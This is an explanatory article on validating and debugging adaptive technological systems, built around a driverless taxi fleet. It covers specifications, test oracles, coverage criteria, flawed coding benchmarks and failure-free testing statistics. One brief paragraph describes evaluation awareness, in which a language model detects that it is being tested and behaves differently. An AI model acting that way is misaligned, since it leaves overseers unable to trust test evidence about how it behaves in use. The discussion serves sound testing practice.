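# Validating and debugging complex adaptive technological systems

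## What makes a system complex and adaptive, and what validation and debugging mean

A complex adaptive technological system is an engineered system with many interacting parts, feedback among those parts, and behaviour that changes with experience. Examples include fleets of automated vehicles, electronic markets, adaptive flight controllers and groups of AI agents that share a task. Validating such a system means checking that it does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. Debugging it means reproducing a failure, finding its cause, repairing it and checking that the repair broke nothing else. Engineers developed most of their methods for both jobs on ordinary software, which a programmer writes to a list of requirements and which stays the same until somebody edits it. Systems that learn differ from ordinary software in several ways, each of which weakens a different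 part of the usual evidence.

Suppose a company runs 500 driverless taxis in one city. Each car has cameras and other sensors, a program that picks out pedestrians and vehicles in the sensor data, and a planner that sets speed and steering. A central dispatcher program assigns cars to passengers. Remote staff help cars that get stuck, and engineers release new software every few weeks.

### Parts, feedback and experience

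Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, defined these systems as ones with many components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. Most of his examples came from outside engineering (ecosystems, immune systems, economies), though he also listed controlling the internet. He warned that the traditional shortcut of studying the parts and adding up their behaviours does not work, because the interactions need study too. Newman, in *Complex Systems*, likewise includes in his definition that the collective behaviour does not follow trivially from that of the individual parts. For example, two taxis that meet in a narrow street may each wait for the other to go first, even though each drives well when tested alone.

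Petty's *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems* lists feedback as one of eight characteristics of complex systems, and separates loops that damp a change from loops that amplify it. The taxi dispatcher could produce both. If it routes cars away from a slow street, the street clears. But slow traffic also keeps each car busy for longer, so the dispatcher runs short of free cars, calls more out of the depot, and slows the traffic further. Petty also notes that relationships between components may be non-linear, so a small cause can have a large effect. Changing how long taxis wait at the kerb by two seconds might go unnoticed on any single trip and still jam a district at rush hour.

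A system can be complex without learning. Petty, for example, counts the weather as a complex system. Adaptation is a separate property, which Holland divided into two problems. The first is rule discovery, the search for plausible new rules to replace those that work badly. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to an outcome. A chess player knows at the end of a game whether they won or lost, but has very little information about which moves led to that result. Anyone debugging an adaptive system faces a similar problem, because they can see the failure but the step that led to it may have occurred thousands of interactions earlier.

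### Four kinds of change

People call a system "adaptive" for at least four different reasons, and test evidence ages differently under each of them.

The pedestrian detector in the taxis is a model trained once and then frozen. It is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The engineers train it on labelled images and then fix its internal numbers, so the same image gives the same output in March and in December. Test results for the detector therefore stay true of it, but the test images can stop matching the street, for instance when a new style of cargo bike becomes popular. Such a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift. Developers usually release language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to continue a text) frozen in the same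 sense, even though their answers vary with the conversation.

*A system replaced by successive versions.* When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, its first images showed a much rockier surface than its designers expected. The mission team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental method based on camera images. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode in proposing spacecraft that would routinely change their functions through software updates while far from Earth. Each version may not change while it runs, but tests of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, and somebody has to argue that they still apply. More fundamentally, Ono and colleagues argue that engineering from a fixed list of requirements assumes people can fully specify the behaviour in advance,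 which they cannot do for a place nobody has visited.

*Online learning* is learning that continues while the system is in use. Holland's classifier system is a small, precisely defined example. It consists of IF/THEN rules, each with a numerical strength. Rules whose conditions match the current signals bid against one another in proportion to their strength. The winners post their own signals and transfer the strength they bid to the rules that supplied the signals they matched. A rule therefore grows stronger only if it receives more strength from later rules than it gave up, or if it triggers an action that brings a reward. Meanwhile, a second procedure combines parts of strong rules into new rules, which replace weak ones. The program can therefore change within hours, without an engineer reviewing the changes.

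*The environment can adapt to the system.* Pedestrians in the taxi city learn that the driverless cars always stop, and some begin to step into the road without looking. The cars' own driving has made this situation far more common than it was in testing, even though the company hasn't changed the software. A hard winter would also change the cars' inputs, but the taxis wouldn't have caused it.

A fleet can undergo all four kinds of change at once. After an accident, a finding that "the system changed" is too vague to act on, because the remedy might be new training data, a return to last month's software, a limit on the dispatcher's learning, or a different way of approaching crossings.

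### Specifications, faults and failures

The system under test is the system whose behaviour the testers examine, as distinct from its environment and the test equipment. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define the environment as all the other systems with which a system interacts, including people and the physical world, and the boundary as the frontier between the system and its environment. The choice of boundary is partly up to the testers. If they test one taxi, the other 499 are part of its environment, but if they test the whole fleet, a standoff between two taxis happens inside the system. Petty lists uncertain boundaries as another mark of complex systems. A team that leaves the remote staff outside the boundary will not test what happens when those staff answer slowly.

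A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a tester to determine whether a given run satisfies it. Many statements in requirement documents are not that precise. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, quoted an example from a 1961 paper: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." No test could determine whether a program had done so, and "the taxi shall drive safely" has the same defect. "The taxi shall not collide with a pedestrian" is much more precise. Because it concerns pedestrians as well as the taxi, a tester has to examine the taxi and its surroundings together.

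Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. Barry Boehm, a software engineer then at the American company TRW, gave the distinction its best-known form. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits to his 1984 article. UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce the article's formal definitions, which are narrower. There, validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements, which leaves out the possibility that the requirements themselves are wrong. Boehm cared about that possibility, and in 1979 he described an order-processing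 project whose programmers did beautiful structured work from a badly chosen starting point. Their product was more error-prone and frustrating than the manual system it replaced.

Practitioners often combine verification and validation. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press), a committee's review of the software for NASA's Space Shuttle, reports that they treated the two as a single effort to make sure the software would work. The distinction matters for adaptive systems because the evidence from verification and the evidence from validation can diverge over time. The taxi company might verify that its cars keep to every speed limit and stopping distance in the specification, and later find that they block ambulances, which the specification didn't cover. Validation also depends on the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the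 builders intend the system to work. For the taxis, that might be the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, without snow.

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is a run in which the system violates its specification. Avižienis and colleagues place the error between the two, as a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. Suppose the training images for the pedestrian detector included almost nobody carrying a large sheet of plywood. That gap leaves a fault in the trained detector, which lies dormant until such a person appears. The detector then outputs "sign" instead of "person", which is an error. Usually no failure follows, because the person stays on the pavement. If the person steps into the road and the planner does not brake, the run ends in a collision, which is a failure.

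Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system obeys a specification that described its purpose badly. Under the narrower definition, the blocked ambulance is a problem for validation to discover, but it isn't a failure, at least until someone amends the specification. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so naming it takes a judgement. In ordinary software, engineers often settle on a line of code. In the plywood case, one engineer could blame the detector, a second the people who collected the images, and a third a planner that relies on a single detector.

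A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a test's output is correct. For collisions, a short program that reads distances from the log is enough. For "the taxi merged considerately", the oracle may be a panel of people who disagree. Obtaining a usable oracle is a large problem in itself. Debugging requires an oracle twice, first to recognise the failure and then to confirm the repair. Each repair also changes the system, so the new version needs fresh validation.

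### A formal frame and its three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework that covers much of this vocabulary. In a cyber-physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, software and physical equipment interact over time. In black-box validation, the tester can choose inputs and observe results but does not know the system's internals, or finds them too complex to reason about. In the table, one taxi is the system under test and one trip is a run.

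| Symbol | Meaning | In the taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| M | system under test | one taxi and its software |
| E | environment | streets, weather, pedestrians and all other traffic |
| x | a sequence of disturbances from the environment | a child runs out at second 4; glare washes out a camera image at second 6 |
| p(x) | disturbance model: a probability distribution over such sequences | how often each sequence occurs on these streets, from logs and expert judgement |
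| s = f(x) | the run that results | positions and speeds of the taxi and everyone nearby, moment by moment |
| ψ | specification | the taxi never hits a pedestrian |

The function f represents the whole interaction between the taxi and the street. It takes a sequence of disturbances x and returns a run f(x). F is the set of sequences x whose run f(x) violates ψ. Three tasks follow from these definitions.

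The simplest task is to find a failure, meaning any member of F. Corso and colleagues call this falsification. It needs no probabilities, and one example is enough to show that the specification does not always hold. One example is enough because "never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property, a claim that some bad event will not occur. A claim that a good event will eventually occur, such as "the taxi reaches its destination", is a liveness property. No finite recording can refute it, because the taxi might still arrive after the recording ends. If the claim includes a deadline, such as "arrives within an hour", a finite recording can refute it.

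However, any single failure may be uninteresting. If a person jumps out one metre in front of a taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the taxi will hit that person whatever its software does. The task is therefore to find the most likely failure, the x in F for which p(x) is greatest, so that engineers can work on something that might plausibly happen.

For a decision about release, the company needs the failure probability, which is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model violates the specification:

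P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] = ∫_F p(x) dx

The expression 1{…} equals one when the run violates ψ and zero otherwise, so its average over the disturbance model is the probability of failure. The integral adds up the probability of everything in F.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last two answers can differ. It assumes that the sequences are separate, countable events. The most likely failure has a probability of one in a million per trip, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in ten million. The total is about one in ten thousand per trip. A team that finds and perfectly repairs the most likely failure removes about 1% of the total failure probability. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would still have about one failure a day.

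All three tasks are hard even if the system doesn't learn. If the environment can do any of ten things each second, a twenty-second run allows 10²⁰ different sequences, and in a mature system very few of them end in failure. Simulation and guided search help, and engineers have a range of algorithms for each task. If a search finds no failures, either F is empty or the search missed them. Proving that F is empty is called formal verification, and it usually requires a mathematical model of the system's internals.

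Corso and colleagues assume that the system and the environment are fixed and only the disturbances vary. The four kinds of change challenge this assumption in different ways. With a frozen detector, f stays fixed, but p(x) may no longer describe the street. A software update changes f and therefore F, removing some old failures and perhaps adding new ones. Online learning changes f from one trip to the next. Including the learner's memory in the state and treating months of service as one long run restores a fixed f, but then the company has observed only one run. When pedestrians adapt to the taxis, p(x) depends on M, and logs from before the launch no longer describe current street conditions.

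Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In the frame's terms, the test inputs contain some cue that ordinary inputs lack, and f responds to it. Even a thousand test runs without a failure would then be weak evidence about how the model behaves when the cue is absent.

Because the disturbance model may not match real conditions, engineers often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when a condition is violated. A monitor in the taxi might stop the car when its cameras and radar give conflicting data about an object ahead. The company must also justify the release, perhaps to a regulator or an insurer. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated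 use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. For the taxis, it would have to include the estimate of P_fail, the justification for the p(x) used to calculate it, and the software version to which both apply.

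## Requirements, oracles and coverage before deployment

Much of the evidence in an assurance case for ordinary software comes from tests that engineers run before release. They first write requirements, then a design that divides the work among parts, then the parts themselves. Testing follows the reverse order, starting with single parts and ending with the customer's tests of the whole system. Engineers call this the V-model because they draw development as one arm of a V and testing as the other.

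### From requirement to acceptance test

One requirement for the driverless taxis is that a taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour shall stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian standing in the lane 25 metres ahead. The designers turn this into a budget, with a requirement on each part. For example, the detector must report the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds, the planner must order braking within another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes must slow the taxi at 6 metres per second squared. A taxi that just meets these requirements covers 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and 16.1 metres while braking, so it stops a little over 3 metres short.

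Unit tests check each part against the figure specified for it. A programmer might feed the planner an invented report of a pedestrian and time the braking order. Integration tests connect the parts and look for errors between them, such as a detector that sends distances in feet to a planner that expects metres. In a system test, the whole taxi drives at a dummy on a track and the testers measure the gap between them when it stops. In acceptance tests, the people who will run the service try the taxi in their own conditions and decide whether to accept it. If the specification left out ambulances, acceptance testing is probably the last chance to notice before the service opens to the public.

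The engineers keep a record throughout that links every requirement to the tests that check it, and every test to a requirement. The record shows which requirements are untested and which code doesn't serve any requirement. It also limits the work after a change. If a supplier alters the brakes, the team can look up which tests depended on the braking figure and rerun those.

### Structural coverage

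Tests written from requirements may not run all of the code, and faults in the code they miss stay hidden. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure a set of tests exercised. The simplest version counts the statements that ran. Civil aviation uses a much stricter version for Level A software, whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, notes that the airborne software standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage at that level.

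A decision is a true-or-false expression that controls what the program does next, and a condition is one of the simple true-or-false parts inside it. To satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program and make every decision and condition both true and false at least once. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

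Suppose the taxi brakes if (A and B) or C, where A means there is an object ahead, B means the gap is closing, and C means remote staff have pressed stop. Four tests are enough to show that each condition can, on its own, change whether the taxi brakes.

| Test | A: object ahead | B: gap closing | C: remote stop | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | brake |
| 2 | false | true | false | do not brake |
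| 3 | true | false | false | do not brake |
| 4 | false | true | true | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 4 only in C, and the result changes in each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of four. With ten conditions there are 1,024 combinations, but the criterion can be met with as few as 11 tests.

Suppose the programmer misplaced a bracket and wrote A and (B or C). The remote stop then works only if there is an object ahead. Test 4 exposes the fault. But a tester could have picked a different fourth test, with an object ahead, no closing gap and the remote stop pressed. The faulty program passes this test and the first three, and together they achieve full coverage of it. So meeting even the strictest coverage criterion in common use shows only that the tests exercised the logic, not that the logic is correct. Coverage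 also can't reveal a missing feature, because a missing feature has no code to cover.

### Four assumptions that learning strains

The conventional sequence assumes that the requirements are complete, an oracle is available, engineers can test the parts separately, and the system in service stays as they tested it. These assumptions hold reasonably well for the braking logic above. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar engineering assumptions that learned components challenge: explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution and independently checkable correctness.

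The pedestrian detector cannot have complete requirements, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The training images stand in for the missing requirement, so whatever they leave out is missing from it too. A target such as "detect 99% of pedestrians" does not fix this, since the missed 1% might be mostly people in wheelchairs. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can give false confidence because it assumes that future data will resemble past data. They also describe how a programmer can misread what a system has learned. An agent that appears to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid may have learned to reach a green square, and its behaviour will look the same until the green is moved to another square.

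A short program can check the planner's braking time, but a person usually has to label each camera image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) call this human effort prohibitively expensive and point out that even experts struggle with some tasks. A security professional, for example, often can't tell whether a program is malicious without running it.

Testing parts separately also gives less information than it used to. Consider two detectors with identical unit test scores, each missing a pedestrian in 1% of video frames. One misses single frames scattered over the day, which barely affects the planner. The other misses ten frames in a row whenever somebody walks past a certain kind of shop window, so at ten frames a second the taxi fails to detect that person for a full second. Zheng and colleagues argue that strong results for one model do not establish that the integrated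 system behaves correctly, because uncertainty and meaning can get lost at each boundary between components. The detector also contains nothing resembling a unit, since no particular group of its internal numbers corresponds to the requirement about cyclists.

That last point also weakens the assumption that a system stays as it was when tested. After a change to the brakes, engineers can use the traceability record to find which tests to repeat. But retraining the detector may change every one of its parameters, so there is no obvious limit to what they should retest. This makes change control, the discipline of deciding what an update invalidates, much harder. A component that learns while in use also changes without any release.

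### Checking outputs without an answer key

In software engineering, the oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct output for a given input. It is older than machine learning, because programs that compute an unknown quantity have always had this problem. Two partial remedies developed for earlier software have become central to testing learned components.

Metamorphic testing replaces the question of whether an output is correct with the question of whether two outputs are consistent. Suppose that the detector finds a pedestrian in a photograph 1,280 pixels wide and draws a box between pixels 300 and 360, counted from the left. The tester flips the photograph left to right. An edge at pixel p should now lie at 1,280 − p, so a correct detector will draw the box between pixels 920 and 980. If it finds nobody in the flipped picture, at least one of its two answers is wrong,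 and the tester can tell without a label for either. In symbols, if d is the detector, z an image, T the change to the input and R the expected change to the output, the test checks whether

d(T(z)) ≈ R(d(z))

to within a chosen tolerance. Here T flips the image and R flips the coordinates of the box. If T darkens the image slightly, R leaves the box where it was.

Somebody still has to choose the relation, and it can be wrong. Flipping a street scene reverses the writing on signs and puts the traffic on the other side of the road. Darkening a picture should leave the right answer unchanged only until it is too dark for anyone to see the pedestrian. The method also can't reveal an error when the detector misses the pedestrian in both pictures, because the two results still satisfy the relation.

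Several tools apply the idea to driving. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two. DeepTest shifts, rotates and otherwise transforms road images to test a network that predicts steering angles. DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow to road scenes, and its developers found new faulty behaviours that way.

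Differential testing instead gives the same input to several systems built for the same job. If one car would turn left and the others right, that input needs checking. Pei and colleagues used such disagreements as the oracle in DeepXplore. Their program starts from an ordinary image that several networks classify the same way, for example as a car. It then computes how each pixel affects each network's output, and adjusts the pixels step by step so that one network becomes less confident of "car" while the others still give that answer. It limits the changes, for instance to differences in lighting, to keep the image valid. On a laptop, the program took about a second on average to find an input that exposed incorrect behaviour. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original road image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the program darkened the image slightly.

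Comparing systems can fail when they share a mistake. Two detectors trained on similar images, almost none of which show a person carrying plywood, may both label such a person "sign". *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) measures this problem in language models that write code. The study gave models vague descriptions of programming tasks and compared repeated answers from the same model. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all ten answers behaved alike for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague tasks, depending on the benchmark variant and the model. For those tasks, a tester would have seen no disagreement to signal that the description was vague. Ten samples from one model are close to the least independent systems a tester could compare, so separately built systems should do better, but this result doesn't show how much better.

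### Neuron coverage

A tester with some kind of oracle still needs to know when to stop testing. Code coverage doesn't help with a neural network, because the network performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code.

They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit in the network that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In a network of five neurons, if one image activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 3 and 4, the coverage is 80%. The random input that ran all of the code covered less than 10% of the neurons. Across 15 models and five datasets, DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than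 the same number of random ones. The analogy with code appealed to other researchers, who soon produced variants. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, applied six of them, including a version of modified condition/decision coverage, to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage means better testing. If coverage is a good target, test suites with more of it should catch more defects. To build the suites, they started from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a network gives the wrong answer. They added a term that rewarded the attack for spreading activity over more neurons, and varied the term's strength. This gave them 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight models, two of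 which predicted steering angles.

Across 64 experimental results, Harel-Canada and colleagues found only two strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and defects detected, and 33 negative ones. Coverage also tended to rise as the images became less natural, with 44 negative correlations between coverage and naturalness and one strong positive one. In 21 results, higher coverage went with a narrower spread of predicted classes. They measured only correlation and don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

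*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short conference paper, argues that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. A tool that seeks high coverage by attacking the network will therefore find errors, but probably because of the attack rather than the coverage.

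Later work has mostly added to the doubts. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Yan and colleagues retrained models on tests from a coverage-driven tool, and coverage increased without a matching rise in model quality. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), one comparison suggested that the earlier criteria do not easily combine good error detection with sensitivity to test diversity.

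The most ambitious redesign, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared in 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with values +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example it ends at 100 if the ±10 tests come first, but at 62.5 if the ±5 tests do, because then all four count. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers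 can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues point out a limitation of all this evidence. Studies of coverage have mostly counted adversarial examples as the defects, but developers also count mistakes in the model's code and badly chosen training settings, and there is no comprehensive benchmark of real faults. So the negative results don't rule out a coverage measure that finds ordinary faults. Still, a taxi company can be fairly confident that a neuron coverage figure is little evidence of whether its car is safe. Zheng and colleagues also report that neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

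### When the oracle is wrong

The oracles discussed so far were scarce or partial, but their answers were trustworthy. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows that an oracle can also be badly wrong. It contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A language model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and must write a change. Hidden tests from the project determine whether the change is correct. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three engineers to each, to remove bad ones.

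OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, covering 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other defects.

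The percentage applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where defective tests should be more common. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. A flawless programmer who could not guess the hidden details might therefore score only about 84%, and the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. Models could guess some of the details because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter name that it recalled from the software's release notes. Training on the answers thus raised scores, while faulty tests lowered them. OpenAI has an interest in how its models score, but it published worked examples that anyone can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

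OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A closer review led by software agents confirmed 200 of these, and human engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have the opposite defect from the `get_annotation` case, with tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a pass on this benchmark isn't reliable evidence either.

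The two kinds of oracle fault combine in a simple way. Let q be the true share of correct outputs, a the share of correct outputs that the oracle rejects, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The measured pass rate is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

An oracle has to be more reliable when failures are rarer. Small values of a (the rate of false alarms) and b (the rate of missed failures) blur comparisons between models on a coding benchmark, but they can swamp the results of testing a taxi. If one simulated trip in 10,000 ends in a real failure, and the oracle wrongly reports a failure in one good trip in 1,000, engineers will receive about eleven failure reports per 10,000 trips, ten of them false. If they respond by making the oracle more lenient, b rises, and the oracle may miss the one real collision.

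### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose that the labels are right, the tests are fair, and the detector and a retrained copy both score 98% on images not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) shows why the two may not be interchangeable. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data set aside from the same source as the training data. Which of these models the procedure returns depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting numbers.

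Epidemic models are a clear example of how different parameters can fit the same early data but predict very different outcomes. In the standard model, infected people pass the disease on at rate β and recover at rate γ. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − γ, so early data can be used to estimate the difference between the two rates but almost nothing else. If cases in a hypothetical outbreak grow by 10% a day, the disease could have β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, or β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05. The model predicts that 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. More data from the first weeks, even if held out for testing, would hardly separate the two.

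In the main experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only such arbitrary details. They checked that the held-out scores agreed, then ran stress tests to examine behaviour that those scores don't measure. Stress tests can score subgroups of the data separately, use data from changed conditions, such as blurred images, or alter an input in a way that should or should not change the answer, much as metamorphic testing does. Models with equal held-out scores behaved differently in these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, prediction from health records and genomics.

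Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains that behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next, even after developers have dealt with the known mismatches between training data and the real world. For the taxi company, a retrained detector is a new component that may behave differently from the old one at night or in rain, whatever its score. The remedy is more stress testing, but somebody has to think of the right stresses. For example, a test for glare will not distinguish two detectors that differ only in how well they detect people carrying plywood.

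Later researchers have mostly built on the result instead of contesting it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies it to comparisons between models in medical imaging. If two training runs of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence that one is better. The study added variation between seeds to an existing estimate of how often claims of superiority are false, and its simulations showed that researchers then need a larger performance advantage to support such a claim. It describes its results as preliminary. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses clinicians' experience to narrow the choice among prostate cancer models that the data alone can't distinguish. In effect, this adds some of the requirements that were missing from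 the training data, which is possible only when someone knows what they are.

### Aviation guidance on learned components

Aviation has the most demanding version of the conventional sequence, so the difficulty of fitting learned components into it is most explicit there. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written for a working group from Airbus, Thales, Safran, the French railway company SNCF and others, stresses two differences from conventional software: learned components depend on data, and learning algorithms are fundamentally random, whereas conventional ones are essentially deterministic. The paper derives seven challenges from these differences. Some, such as specifying the function, ensuring that the data represent the conditions of use, and verifying the result, correspond directly to the strained assumptions. Another is estimating the probability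 of failure, which takes enormous amounts of testing at the low rates aviation expects. The group covered only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, which it considered a reasonable first step.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning takes a similar approach. It keeps the V-model's tracing and checking of each step, and adds steps for data and training, which it calls learning assurance. An applicant must define the operating domain in detail and show that the data are complete and representative of it. The test data must be independent of the training data. The applicant must also verify the model after training, and again after engineers have converted it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion can change its behaviour. The paper is non-binding guidance and covers only models that the developer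 freezes before approval. It could therefore apply to a network that recognises runways if the network's weights stay fixed in service, but not to a flight controller that keeps learning in the air.

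## How much failure-free operation proves

The most direct evidence about a system's failure probability comes from running the system and counting its failures. If the system rarely fails, the count may stay at zero for a long time, and the company then has to decide what it can claim after seeing no failures.

### The 3/b rule

Suppose the taxis drive n miles and nobody dies. Let r be the unknown chance of a death in any one mile. Assume that r never changes and that events in one mile don't affect the next. The chance of driving all n miles without a death is then

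(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The company wants to claim that r is below some limit b. If r were exactly b, the chance of a clean record would be e^(−bn), and for any larger r it would be smaller still. The company therefore drives until e^(−bn) has fallen to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, that takes

n = ln 20 / b ≈ 3/b

The unit can be a mile, a flight hour or a question put to a language model. Statisticians call the result 95% confidence, meaning that a fleet with a failure rate of b or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that r is below b.

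*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the calculation to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so b is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 500 taxis would need two and a half years if they never stopped to charge or pick up passengers.

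A single death makes the test much longer. The company must then drive far enough that a fleet with the human death rate would be unlikely to have had one death or none, which takes about 4.7/b, or 435 million miles. Measuring the rate takes more driving than showing it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Deaths are rarer with safer cars, so cars ten times safer than human drivers would need 88 billion miles.

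### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation sets stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. That is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years. By the 3/b rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long, about 340 years. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that more than ten copies are rarely available.

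When a program fails, engineers usually repair it and test it again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the improving record to predict how the latest version will perform. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the probability by a factor of about four.

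At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve still holds at such low failure rates. Faster testing helps, but not enough. If a system that receives one input a minute were tested at a thousand times its normal speed to a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years.

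Growth models also have a weakness that more testing time wouldn't fix. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a trend towards fewer failures does not mean that every update is an improvement. The prediction has to hold for the version now on the road. If the last update made the system worse, the curve will not reflect this until the next failure.

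For driverless cars, such a curve can be fitted to disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, because they are much more frequent than crashes. But nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, and drivers who have come to trust the car may miss real danger. Drivers probably pay less attention as the car improves, which can lower the count without making the car safer. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in disengagements useful for planning test drives but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe.

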